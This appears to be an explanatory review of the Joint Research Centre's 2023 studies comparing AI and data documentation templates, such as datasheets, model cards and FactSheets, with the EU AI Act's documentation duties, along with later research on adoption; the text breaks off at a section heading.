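# The Joint Research Centre's review of data and AI documentation approaches in the European policy context

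## AI documentation and the draft AI Act up to 2022

In 2023 researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research body, published two papers on AI documentation, the practice of recording in a structured form what a dataset, model or AI system is, how its makers built it and what it is for. Developers had been doing this voluntarily, with templates such as datasheets and model cards, and the European Union was preparing to make a form of it compulsory through its AI Act. The papers compared the templates with the draft Act's requirements. Many of the templates fit the draft's concern with risks to people's rights and safety, but most describe data and models and leave out much that the draft requires about the complete system, such as the hardware it runs on and how people oversee it.

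In *Documenting high-risk AI* (the coverage study), published in the May 2023 issue of the magazine *IEEE Computer*, Isabelle Hupont, Marina Micheli, Blagoj Delipetrev, Emilia Gómez and Josep Soler Garrido compared six documentation approaches with the Commission's draft of the AI Act. These approaches are published templates or procedures for documenting data or AI. Micheli, Hupont and colleagues (2023), the same team without Gómez, widened the survey to 36 approaches in *The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches in the European policy context* (the landscape review), which went online in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* on 28 October 2023. The landscape review describes the field as of autumn 2022, because its literature search stopped in October 2022. The text still treats the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as awaiting adoption, although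 the EU adopted it that same month.

The JRC supplies the Commission with research and does not itself propose laws. It describes its output as "independent, evidence-based science for policy" in the catalogue entry for a report by Ballario, Calza and colleagues (2026). The landscape review carries a disclaimer that its views are "purely those of the authors" and state no official position of the Commission, so a company could not cite it as the regulator's position on what counts as adequate documentation. Because of their position, the authors also measured other people's templates against a bill that the Commission, their own institution, had written, without asking whether the bill's demands were the right ones.

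### What the early templates record

Documentation matters more for machine learning than for ordinary software because the two are built differently. As Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) explain in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, a person writes the logic of ordinary software explicitly, whereas in machine learning the developer specifies a framework and the system learns the rest from data. The result is often a black box that returns answers without reasons. The finished model reveals little about who collected the training data, which people the data leave out, or what uses the developer considered proper. This information is hard to recover unless someone records it during development.

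Micheli and colleagues identify six proposals, published between 2018 and 2021, as the most influential approaches to documenting data and AI. They chose the six based on citations, uptake among practitioners and the standing of the institutions behind them. Four concern data.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018 and published the journal version in 2021. They modelled datasheets on those in the electronics industry, where a component comes with a sheet stating its characteristics and recommended use. Datasets had no equivalent, so people reused them for purposes their makers had never considered. A dataset's creator fills in a datasheet by answering questions in prose. Brajovic and colleagues sort the questions into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The composition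 questions, for instance, cover what each record represents, what is missing and whether the data could identify individuals. The maintenance questions cover who will correct errors and how to reach them.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, also in 2018, for natural language processing, the branch of AI that works with text and speech. They worried that a system trained on the language of one group may work badly for another, and that readers of published results can seldom tell whose language was used. A data statement explains why the texts were chosen and describes the variety of the language, the age, gender and background of the speakers and of the people who labelled the data, and the situation in which the speech or writing took place. Bender and Friedman wanted a long version for academia, industry and government and a short one for end users and other non-experts.

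The dataset nutrition label, by Sarah Holland and colleagues (2018), is meant to help data scientists decide quickly whether a dataset is fit to use. Like a food label, it presents information in standard modules. The publisher writes some of them by hand, such as the source of the data and the meaning of each variable, and software computes others, such as summary statistics and correlations. Automation saves effort and makes labels easy to compare, but Micheli and colleagues point out that the computed parts of such tools generally work on tables and cannot handle images, video, audio or sensor data.

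In 2021, Ben Hutchinson and colleagues proposed an accountability framework for machine-learning datasets. They argued that datasets are a kind of infrastructure, which teams build through a series of decisions for which nobody is later held accountable. Their framework borrows from software engineering and has the team write a document at each stage, rather than one form at the end. The team sets out what the dataset must achieve and how it is designed, keeps a diary of the work, reports the test results and writes a maintenance plan. This is the most laborious of the six approaches, and the only one of the four data proposals whose main product is a record of decisions as the team makes them.

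Model cards turn from the data to the trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019, against a background of models that had erred more often on groups already at a disadvantage in society. A model card has nine sections, and the developer enters in each roughly the following:

1. **Model details:** who developed the model, when, which version and of what type.
2. **Intended use:** the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that fall outside them.
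3. **Factors:** the groups of people, instruments or conditions across which performance may vary.
4. **Metrics:** the measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them.
5. **Evaluation data:** the datasets behind the reported results.
6. **Training data:** the same information for the data the model learned from, as far as the developer can give it.
7. **Quantitative analyses:** the results, broken down by the factors in the third section.
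8. **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them.
9. **Caveats and recommendations:** anything else a prospective user should know.

The seventh section is central to the design because its breakdown shows when a model works well for most people but badly for a few, which a single accuracy figure can hide.

Matthew Arnold and colleagues at IBM published *FactSheets* in 2019 to inform customers of AI services. A customer usually buys a service that may combine several models, and has no access to the individual parts. In a FactSheet, the supplier answers questions about the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. Arnold and colleagues took the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which manufacturers in other industries state that a product meets a standard. Of the six proposals, this one is closest to European product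 law, which relies on similar declarations.

None of the six proposals was binding. A developer could leave a section blank, fill it with generalities or skip the documentation altogether, and Micheli and colleagues quote a 2022 assessment that documentation was still "uncommon" in the development of algorithmic systems. They found no explicit focus on regulatory compliance anywhere in their sample, which they attributed to the early stage of the legislation.

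### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The AI Act began as a draft regulation that the European Commission presented in April 2021. The draft's *Explanatory Memorandum* describes a risk-based scheme that bans a few practices, places light transparency duties on some systems, and sets a full range of requirements for high-risk systems, meaning those that may harm health, safety or fundamental rights.

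Under the draft AI Act, an AI system could be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applied if the system was a safety component of a product such as a machine or a medical device, or was itself such a product, and EU law already required an outside body to assess that product. The second applied if the system's use was listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Software that ranked job applicants, for example, was on the list and therefore high-risk, regardless of its technical sophistication. The Commission could add further uses within the eight areas if they posed a comparable risk.

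The draft Act placed most duties on the provider. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper that sets the Commission's text beside comments from Italy, defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to place it on the market or put it into service under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". The draft's "user" was the organisation or professional operating the system. In the recruitment example, the software firm is the provider, the employer is the user, and the applicant is neither.

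Article 11 obliged the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system went on the market and to keep it up to date. The file had to demonstrate compliance and give authorities all the information they needed to check it. (The duty survives in the law as it now stands, with a simplified option for smaller companies, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page.) Annex IV set the minimum contents, under eight headings:

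1. A general description of the system, including its intended purpose, its version, the hardware it runs on, its connections to other hardware and software, and the instructions for use.
2. A detailed account of its parts and its development: design choices and the reasons for them, architecture, computing resources, training data and where they came from, human oversight measures, and testing, with signed and dated test reports.
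3. Information on how the system operates and how people monitor and control it, including its limits and foreseeable unintended outcomes.
4. The risk management system.
5. Changes to the system over its lifetime.
6. The harmonised standards that the provider applied or, failing those, the solutions it adopted instead.
7. A copy of the EU declaration of conformity.
8. The plan for monitoring performance after sale.

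Much of the information under the second heading of Annex IV also appears in datasheets and model cards. The annex used the word "datasheets" for training data but did not prescribe a format. The remaining headings drew more on the files that manufacturers keep on products such as lifts and pacemakers.

Article 13 of the draft Act required every high-risk system to come with instructions for use containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that users could understand. The provider had to identify itself and state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that users could expect, and the circumstances that might lower it. It also had to disclose known or foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and the system's performance for the groups of people on whom it would be used. Where appropriate, the provider also had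 to include specifications for the input data and information about the training data. The instructions also had to cover any changes planned in advance, the human oversight measures, and the system's expected lifetime and maintenance needs.

These documents had legal effects that no model card has. The draft defined a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Compliance was assessed in light of that purpose, so the provider's own descriptions helped determine what its system had to do to comply. Users had to follow the instructions, and anyone who changed the intended purpose of a system already on the market took over the provider's obligations.

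Article 11 of the draft named national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that states designate to assess products, as readers of the technical documentation. Yet for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including recruitment, the draft provided for assessment by "internal control", in which the provider checks its own system against its own documentation. Authorities could demand the documentation, but nobody outside the company had to read it before the system went on sale. The European Commission cited notified bodies' limited experience outside product safety and proposed limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Outside assessment remained the rule for AI in products that already required it and, in some circumstances, for biometric identification. In recruitment, the information required by Article 13 was meant for the employer, and neither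 it nor the technical documentation was addressed to job applicants.

### From voluntary practice to legal duty

The Commission proposed mandatory documentation because inspectors would need it to check the draft's other requirements for high-risk systems, which covered data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Inspectors cannot verify most of these by watching a system run. They cannot see, for example, whether the provider examined its training data for bias. The Commission therefore called information on how a system was developed and how it performs "essential to verify compliance". Opacity towards users was a further concern, because an employer who cannot interpret a system's ranking cannot use it properly. The proposal also had a commercial motive. Some member states were considering their own AI rules, and a single set of requirements would let a provider sell across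 the EU with one set of documentation. Micheli and colleagues see the same move from voluntary practice to legal requirement in other EU laws on data and platforms, though the AI Act specifies the contents of the documentation in the most detail.

However, the draft gave providers little guidance on how much to write. Article 15 required an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gave no figure. Article 10 required training data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, a standard that no large dataset meets if taken literally. Brajovic and colleagues, writing during the negotiations, found the requirements very abstract and without a starting point for applying them in a company.

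The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act followed the usual approach of EU product law, in which the statute sets general requirements and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write these standards. Once the reference of a finished standard is published in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard on accuracy, for example, could specify which measures to use, how to run the tests and how to report the results. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must show that its own solution satisfies the law. Under the draft, providers of biometric identification had a stronger incentive to follow the standards, because they could assess their own systems if they applied the standards in full, but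 otherwise had to involve a notified body. Where standards were missing or inadequate, the Commission could issue common specifications that carried the same presumption of conformity.

The arrangement depends on the standards being ready, and in 2021 and 2022 they were not. Standards bodies were drafting them while legislators were still negotiating the text that the standards were supposed to set out in detail. Existing documentation templates could supply content for them. A completed datasheet gave its author no presumption of conformity, but its questions could be included in a standard that did. Hupont and colleagues assessed existing documentation approaches as a basis for such standards.

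## How six approaches compared with the draft Act's requirements

Annex IV of the draft AI Act is hard to compare directly with documentation templates because their formats differ. The annex consists of dense paragraphs, each of which may call for several facts, while a datasheet is a series of questions and a model card is a set of headings. Hupont and colleagues therefore broke the draft's documentation duties into 20 information elements, each a single item such as a system's intended purpose or the origin of its training data, and examined how far six existing approaches covered them.

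*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that proposes a new template, summarises the results as a ranking, without a score for each approach. Because Hupont led the coverage study and co-wrote this summary, it is good evidence of what the study found but not an independent check of those findings.

### The six approaches and their ranking

Hupont and colleagues chose the most widely used approaches. Datasheets, the dataset nutrition label and the accountability framework describe data, model cards describe models, and FactSheets describe AI services. The sixth is a framework for classifying AI systems, published in 2022 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The comparison leaves out data statements, which the landscape review counts among the six most influential approaches.

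The OECD framework serves a different purpose from the other five approaches. Golpayegani (2025), in *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, describes it as a tool for assessing the potential risks and benefits of a particular use of AI. It has five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output. Users of the framework record, among other things, the industry and business function in which a system operates, who uses it, whom it affects and what redress those people have. A datasheet describes only the data, so it doesn't cover most of this information.

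FactSheets covered the most overall, followed by model cards and the OECD framework. Most of the approaches did well on the data-related elements, especially datasheets, the nutrition label and the accountability framework. But those three lacked the technical information about the AI system that the draft required.

This order probably reflects what each approach is meant to describe. A FactSheet covers a whole service, and a service on sale is close to what the draft calls a system. A model is one component of a system, and a dataset is even further from being one.

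Golpayegani and colleagues cite the coverage study as evidence that existing approaches also leave out risk management. The omission is serious because Article 9 of the draft required the provider to run a continuous process for finding and reducing risks, and Annex IV required the technical documentation to describe that process.

Because the six approaches were chosen for their popularity, the ranking also cannot rule out that a lesser-known approach would fit the draft Act better. Developers had adopted the popular templates for their own purposes, before any law required them. Micheli and colleagues later looked at 36 approaches and found the same shortage of information about complete systems.

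### An illustration: a tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a firm sells a tool for ranking job applicants. One program extracts the text of each CV, a model scores it, a rule passes the top 50 applicants to the recruiter, and a screen displays the ranking. Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Stronger Together* to distinguish systems from models. They treat résumé-screening software as a system and a model as a stand-alone object that may become part of one.

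The table shows what three documents would contribute to six items from Annex IV if the firm completed each document conscientiously. The entries are illustrative, follow the templates' main headings, and are not results of the coverage study.

| Annex IV item | Datasheet | Model card | FactSheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose of the tool | Suitable uses of the data only | Intended use of the scoring model | Intended use of the service |
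| Origin of the training data | Yes, in detail | In outline | In outline |
| Accuracy | No | Yes, for the model | Yes, for the service |
| Human oversight | No | No set section | Not a main topic |
| Hardware the tool runs on | No | No set section | Not a main topic |
| Risk management | No | Possible harms, but not the process | Safety information, but not the process |

The firm could use the documents together, as their designers intended. A model card should refer to any datasheets for the data behind the model, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). A FactSheet records whether such datasheets exist, according to *A Formal Model for Artificial Intelligence Applications in Automation Systems* (2024). Even with all three documents, the firm would have little information for the last three rows.

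To assess human oversight, for example, an inspector would want to know whether the recruiter can see the applicants below the cut-off, overrule the ranking, and understand why someone came 51st. These are features of the screen and the cut-off rule, and a complete account of the data and the model could omit them.

Hardware is a less clear case, because a developer can add it to a model card. Pistilli and colleagues describe how the BigScience research project used the model card for its language model BLOOM to list the hardware others would need to reproduce the training. Annex IV also called for the computing resources used in development, but it separately required a description of the hardware on which the finished system is meant to run. The recruitment tool, for example, might be developed on a rented cluster of processors and run on an employer's office server.

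The rows that look complete have weaknesses too. A model card would report how accurately the model scores applicants from different groups, but the ranking will be worse than those results suggest if the extraction software garbles CVs with an unusual layout. Annex IV also required test logs and signed reports, which a model card's table of results does not replace.

The draft Act's risk classification depended on a system's intended purpose, which the templates cover in little detail. Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues (2024), in *Use case cards*, found that model cards, FactSheets and the OECD framework address it only "in very broad terms", and that the published examples lack the detail needed for complex legal questions. FactSheets, for instance, include the question "What is the intended use of the service output?" The recruitment firm could reply that the ranking helps employers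 find suitable candidates. To determine the risk level, an assessor would also need to know who operates the tool, whom it affects, what its inputs and outputs are, how people might foreseeably misuse it and in what field it is used.

Golpayegani and colleagues used two international standards to work out what a proper risk management record would contain. It would describe the system's context, the policies, responsibilities and resources for managing risk, and the steps taken before, during and after operation. It would also give the results, listing each risk with its likelihood, severity, sources and consequences. A model card's section on ethical considerations might mention that the tool could score women lower than men, but that would supply only one entry in the results and leave out who is responsible for acting on it.

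### Limits of measuring coverage

Coverage depends on what information a template has a place for, so a vague or false answer would not reduce it. For example, a firm could give the origin of its training data as "public and proprietary sources". *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites studies in which model cards, datasheets and similar documents were often inconsistent or incomplete, and in which developers lacked a clear purpose or organisational incentive for writing them. Micheli and colleagues warn that open-ended questionnaires may create a "transparency fallacy", an apparent remedy with no real effect, unless the questions are clear and narrow. They left to future research the question of whether the information developers enter is detailed and accurate enough.

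Some documentation problems remain whichever template a provider chooses. If the recruitment firm bought its model or training data from another company, it must still explain in its technical documentation how the data was labelled, which it may not know. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that this makes documentation a collective task, in which companies have to exchange information that is often confidential. They add that some risks depend on the context of use and may not appear until deployment, and that the draft was unclear about which later changes oblige a provider to update the documentation.

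The number of elements is a matter of judgement as well. An earlier analysis of Annex IV, which Golpayegani also led, identified 50 elements, while Hupont and colleagues identified 20. Both counts are defensible, because the annex's opening item lists the system's intended purpose, developer, date and version, which one reader may count as a single element and another as four. Golpayegani and colleagues, who include contributors to both analyses, concede that neither analysis fully covers the technical and risk management documentation that the draft required.

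Splitting the elements of a list more finely can change how approaches rank, even when the documents stay the same. In an invented example, a list has 20 elements, 5 about data and 15 about the rest of the system. A datasheet covers only the 5 data elements, or 25% of the list. A FactSheet covers 2 data elements and 8 others, or 50%. If each data element is split into three, the list grows to 30. The datasheet then covers 15 elements, or 50%, and moves ahead of the FactSheet, which covers 14, or 47%.

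*Use case cards* graded each approach as having good coverage, coverage from a technical perspective only, or no coverage, based on publicly available examples. A template with good questions but poorly completed examples could therefore do worse than it would in a comparison of blank forms.

These objections affect some of the coverage study's results more than others. The finding that data templates lack information about the system is secure, because a datasheet has no question about how a recruiter overrules a ranking, and dividing the law more finely would not change that. FactSheets' lead over model cards is less secure, because it could depend on how many elements the study split each topic into and how strictly it graded partial answers.

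### The case for model cards as a compliance tool

In June 2023, a month after the coverage study appeared, Pistilli and colleagues were more hopeful about model cards. They argued that the model card, which began as a documentation tool, "can also become a regulatory compliance instrument". All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, and one of them, Margaret Mitchell, had led the team that invented model cards.

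The draft Act required information about data, technical documentation and information for users, and the Joint Research Centre's reviewers argue that a model card already contains much of it. They consider the format especially suitable for Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV, and expected providers to use it for those provisions. In their view, the card's entries on intended use, limitations and evaluation mirror Article 13. They also note that the original model card proposal called for evidence that a model performs about equally well for the different groups it may affect, which is the kind of evidence discrimination law calls for.

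Pistilli and colleagues also describe a way to keep documentation attached to a model as it passes from one company to another. The licence of BigCode, an open AI project, requires anyone who shares its model to include the original model card. Anyone who shares a modified version must document the changes and supply a card of the same or better quality. If the recruitment firm had built its tool on such a model, it would at least have had the supplier's account of the model to start from. Such a licence would partly solve the problem of missing information from suppliers, although it cannot ensure that the original card is accurate.

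Despite their difference in tone, both papers see a regulatory use for templates that AI developers devised for themselves. Model cards ranked just below FactSheets in the coverage study, which is consistent with the claim that they hold much of what the law requires, although the ranking does not show how much. Pistilli and colleagues do not check model cards against Annex IV item by item, so they do not measure what the cards omit. Their distinction between systems and models suggests what is missing, since the draft regulated the recruitment tool and a model card describes only the model inside it. The firm could use the card as the scoring model section of its technical documentation, but would have to write the sections on oversight, hardware and risk management from other sources.

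### From templates to standards

Hupont and colleagues also assessed whether the templates could serve as a basis for harmonised standards. Four of the five authors considered the idea again in the landscape review, and judged that existing approaches were well suited to informing users and could evolve into standards for assessing compliance.

Golpayegani and colleagues report that the Commission's draft request to the European standards organisations, dated December 2022, did not call for standards on documenting data, models or AI systems, so the organisations' work plan contained none. The official version followed in May 2023, the same month as the coverage study, and Golpayegani found no request in it for standards on technical documentation either. The international standard ISO/IEC 12792 now sets out a taxonomy of information elements for AI transparency, but the Commission had not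 asked for it as a way of meeting the Act's documentation duties.

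## The review of 36 documentation approaches

In the landscape review, Micheli and colleagues looked beyond the six popular templates in the coverage study and sorted the approaches they found by subject, format, readership and purpose. They did not repeat that study's item-by-item comparison with Annex IV, so their results show what kinds of documentation existed in 2022 but not how well any one of them would satisfy the Act.

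### The search

Because a handful of recent papers had shaped the field, the authors followed citations instead of searching by keyword. They started from the six proposals they considered most influential, including datasheets and model cards. On Google Scholar, which also indexes preprints, they found 1,858 works that had cited at least one of the six by October 2022. The six papers' own references added another 379, for a total of 2,237.

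Two of the four authors checked each title and abstract, which left 87 papers. At least two authors then examined each paper in depth, and the team kept 35. Adding the six starting papers made 41. These describe 36 approaches, because five approaches had two papers each. The nutrition label, for example, has a first and a second version.

To qualify, a paper had to propose an original approach. An adaptation of a general template to one field counted if it added new questions. Micheli and colleagues excluded surveys, commentaries and theoretical work. They also excluded software that automates existing templates, such as the Model Card Toolkit, and work mainly about machine-readable formats, which let computers search across many documents. They reasoned that such work does not propose new information to record. Excluding it is sensible for a catalogue of what each approach records, but this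 removed much of the work on automation and on finding data, both of which they then reported as rare.

### What the approaches cover

Researchers published three or four new approaches a year between 2018 and 2020, then 14 in 2021 and 11 in the first ten months of 2022. Of the 36 approaches, 18 cover only data, four cover only models and 14 cover both.

The approaches use four methods. The table shows how many use each one, along with the strengths, weaknesses and possible regulatory uses that Micheli and colleagues discuss.

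| Method | Approaches | Strength | Weakness | Possible use under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 15 | Detail; makes developers reflect on misuse | Laborious; open questions can draw vague answers | Information for authorities and assessment bodies |
| Information sheet | 15 | Short and structured, often one page | Less depth than a questionnaire | Instructions for use; comparing datasets |
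| Set of widgets (modules that combine into a document) | 4 | Quick overview, easy to compare | Computed modules mostly need data in tables | Detailed metrics for authorities; finding datasets |
| Checklist | 2 | Works as a to-do list during development | Yes-or-no answers lack depth | Audits and compliance checks |

Fifteen of the 36 approaches are general in scope and 21 are specialised, for example in health data, art, journalism or images of people, although the review's text describes most as general. The division is loose, since one of the 21 has "machine learning" as its speciality. Specialised templates came later than general ones. The review expected more to follow and welcomed the trend because some high-risk uses, such as face recognition, raise questions that general templates do not cover.

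The review also records the personas, or types of reader, that each approach addresses. Thirty-two approaches address developers, 15 address auditors, and 14 address data governance officers, who manage an organisation's data. Thirteen address users of AI systems and 12 address regulators. Only six address the people whose data a system uses or whom it affects, and six address society at large, including journalists and the public.

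Micheli and colleagues conclude that less than a third of the approaches cater specifically to users and affected groups in society. In a recount of their annex table, however, 18 of the 36 approaches name users, data subjects or society among their main readers. The number falls to eight only if users are left out. The shortage is therefore much worse for affected people, such as rejected job applicants, than for the employers who operate a system, who were the intended readers under Article 13 of the draft Act.

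According to the review's text, 23 approaches are concerned with ethics, 16 with accountability, 11 with reproducibility, six with quality, three with trust and two with discoverability, meaning how easily others can find a dataset or model. Many approaches have more than one aim. The annex table lists ethics 25 times, but this leaves the ranking unchanged. Four of the six partly automated approaches are described as widget sets in the text, but only three are marked that way in the table.

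### Two groups of laws and three gaps

Micheli and colleagues divide EU digital policy into two groups with different documentation needs. Risk-oriented laws are meant to prevent harm. They include the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI to prove their claims. Innovation-oriented laws are meant to increase data sharing. The Data Governance Act regulates intermediaries that help organisations share data. The Data Act gives users of connected machines, such as smart appliances, a right to access the data their machines generate and to share it with other companies. The EU is also funding "data spaces", shared infrastructure for exchanging data within sectors such as health and energy.

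The 36 approaches suit risk-oriented laws better than innovation-oriented ones, since their most common aims are ethics and accountability. They are more useful to an inspector who needs to know how a particular system could cause harm than to a company that needs to find someone else's dataset, judge its quality and decide whether it suits a purpose its maker may never have considered. Even when they address risk, they deal more with harm to individuals, such as discrimination, than with harm to society, such as the spread of disinformation.

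Data sharing and reuse is one of three gaps the review identifies. The review favours more templates that describe a dataset without tying it to one application. Only two approaches aim at discoverability, although practitioners often name it as one of the most significant benefits of documentation, according to *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a review for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit organisation in Washington.

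Another gap concerns the AI system as a whole. Micheli and colleagues name as missing how users interact with the system and oversee it, what hardware and software it runs on, and the setting in which it operates. The annex table marks 14 approaches as covering an "AI system", but the label means only that an approach covers both data and models, so a template with that label can still omit these subjects. Winecoff and Bogen add that a component may behave differently once it is built into a larger system.

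The landscape review gives four examples of approaches that focus on complete systems, though one of them may not qualify. Winecoff and Bogen sorted 37 documentation frameworks, with separate categories for data, models and systems. They class one of the four, a set of templates for language technology by Angelina McMillan-Major and colleagues, under data and models. They place only eight of the 37 in the systems category.

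The remaining gap is documentation for large online platforms. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to manage the risks of their services, and gives auditors, authorities and approved researchers a role in checking them. Micheli and colleagues found no approach designed for content moderation, recommendation or search. A model card would be a poor substitute because it could show that a ranking model predicts clicks equally well for every group of users, yet omit that the service as a whole spreads false stories faster than true ones.

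### How the search shaped the gaps

The JRC review acknowledges that its six starting papers determined what it could find. Four of the six deal only with data, which may partly explain why half the sample does too. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) offers a check on this because it used a keyword search instead. It searched Scopus for terms such as "AI documentation" and "model cards" and reviewed 39 papers. (The lead author is not the Arnold who proposed FactSheets.) It classed 41% of the approaches as documenting data, 37% models and 19% systems. Models have a larger share than in the JRC review, partly because there was no category for data and models together, but whole systems are still a minority. Developers are again the largest readership, at 61% against 11% for end users.

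The choice of starting papers probably did more to distort the finding on data sharing. Micheli and colleagues concede that they may have under-represented both documentation for data subjects under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and work on the FAIR (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable) principles for managing data. Those are roughly the qualities they found missing. A search that starts from papers on responsible AI and excludes machine-readable formats is likely to miss much of the FAIR work. The finding is therefore sound for AI documentation templates, but it does not show that data documentation in general neglects reuse. Leaving out GDPR documentation may also have lowered the number of approaches for data subjects.

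Guidelines outside the 36 approaches covered some of the missing information about systems. In *A comprehensive review of techniques for documenting artificial intelligence*, Königstorfer (2024) reviewed 38 papers, drawing heavily on medicine and information systems. Some of the guidelines in that sample cover whether a person can overrule the AI's prediction, and others cover what hardware the system needs. None of the works that Königstorfer cites on these two points is among the 36 approaches, although most had appeared before October 2022. Standards writers could borrow from them, but each covers only part of what regulators ask for, and it is unclear how to combine them. Königstorfer also found that few guidelines cover detecting errors and reducing harm.

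The finding on platforms has a possible exception. Winecoff and Bogen cite the "system cards" that Facebook presented on its AI blog in 2021 and a related 2022 framework by Chavez Procope and colleagues. Both describe whole systems, and Facebook runs one of the largest platforms, but the landscape review includes neither. A search of academic citations can easily miss a company's blog post, so the finding that no approach covers platforms is less well supported than the finding that few cover systems, which other reviews confirm.

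Isabelle Hupont, one of the review's authors, wrote one of the 36 approaches with Emilia Gómez. It documents uses of affective computing, which is AI that detects or responds to emotions. Micheli and colleagues cite it as one of three examples that fit the risk-oriented laws, without commenting on the connection. They would have done better to disclose it, but one entry can change any of the counts by at most one.

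### Evidence from practice

The figures for readers reflect the audiences the designers intended. Micheli and colleagues did not examine whether those people read the documents or found them useful. They left tests with non-experts, adoption, and the work of producing documentation to future research.

The designers had seldom tested their approaches either. Of the 37 frameworks that Winecoff and Bogen analysed, eight came with empirical evidence about their use, and only one, Data Cards, had been studied with practitioners in their workplaces. Königstorfer found no approach that auditors or governance experts had evaluated. The landscape review's count of 15 approaches for auditors is therefore less reassuring, because an approach can list auditors as readers even if no one asked an auditor what to include.

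The few studies of people who read documentation give mixed results. In an experiment by Karen Boyd (2021), described by Winecoff and Bogen, 23 practitioners received a dataset and a scenario, and some also received documentation of the data. Those with the documentation were more likely to notice ethical problems unprompted. Many of the others recognized the problems when the researcher pressed them, and both groups had trouble planning what to do. In another study, a significant proportion of non-technical practitioners could not correctly identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. Instructions for use may have the same problem, since employers and other operators without technical training have to understand them.

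Public model cards show how much developers write when no law requires it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that about 67% of models on Hugging Face had a card, and that the median card was about 238 words long. That is too short to cover the first two headings of Annex IV. Longer cards tend to focus on technical matters. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a check of 100 cards in which over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but over 80% did not address interpretability (how well people can understand the model's workings).

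The figure for evaluation may be too high, since an analysis of 32,000 cards that Winecoff and Bogen cite found evaluation results in fewer than 30% of them. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used software to extract structured records for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The records rarely contained much about limitations, safety risks or environmental impact. Some of these gaps may not be real, because software can miss information written in ordinary prose. Most of these cards also accompany models that people share freely, and a company with a legal duty to document a high-risk system it sells might write far more.

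*From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed later review of dataset documentation, and it also examines the work that documentation requires. The researchers searched academic databases and the web in February 2025 and selected 59 publications from 1,582 items. These publications present 51 tools and eight studies of tools in use. Thirty-one of the tools appeared between 2022 and 2024, so the growth that Micheli and colleagues observed continued after their search ended. Designers did not mention involving users or other stakeholders in the design of 30 tools. They involved these groups in some way for ten tools, and built what they learned into only two.

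Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues argue that designers overlook much of the labour their tools require. In one study they cite, creating a FactSheet template took between six and 24 hours. The person filling in the form must also obtain information that other departments hold. Datasheets, for example, include a question about how much crowdworkers were paid, which an engineer may have no way of finding out. Other tools include questions about whether a dataset might offend people or which viewpoints would be harmful to include, and technical staff often lack the training to judge this.

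Automation removes some of the documentation work, but someone has to check the output. Twenty-six of the 51 tools are partly or fully automated, compared with six of the 36 approaches the JRC reviewed. These figures are not directly comparable because the JRC excluded software for automating existing templates.

The later reviews differ on adoption. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues describe it as stagnant and partly blame designers, who tend to leave how a tool fits into a company's systems and routines to future work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners and finds that companies increasingly adopt documentation, guidelines and similar tools, although these often suit particular products poorly. It draws on broader evidence about what happens inside companies, but it groups documentation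 with other tools, so it does not show how much documentation itself has spread. Only 62 of the 161 studies included participants from the United Kingdom or Europe, so the findings may not hold for the companies most exposed to EU law.

Micheli and colleagues call for new approaches to fill the three gaps, but Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues want researchers in their field to pause the design of new tools and study why companies do not adopt the existing ones. They rely largely on papers about tools and did not interview practitioners, but the workplace studies that Winecoff and Bogen collected support their main point. Companies seldom prioritise documentation unless a regulation or a client requires it, and staff believe it counts less towards promotion than work on the product. Some staff copy text from other systems' documentation or leave questions blank.

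The two positions are easier to reconcile for high-risk AI. A template on human oversight would still fill a gap, and the Act would give companies the external reason they had lacked to write documentation. But the Act would not give the engineer access to the payroll records or the training to judge who might be harmed. A provider would have to arrange both before even a well-designed form could result in a reliable file.

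## The adopted AI Act, new templates and standards, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but as of December 2026 providers of high-risk AI systems still do not have to produce the documentation it requires. The EU postponed that duty in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which gives late standards as one reason.

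### The documentation duties after the Omnibus

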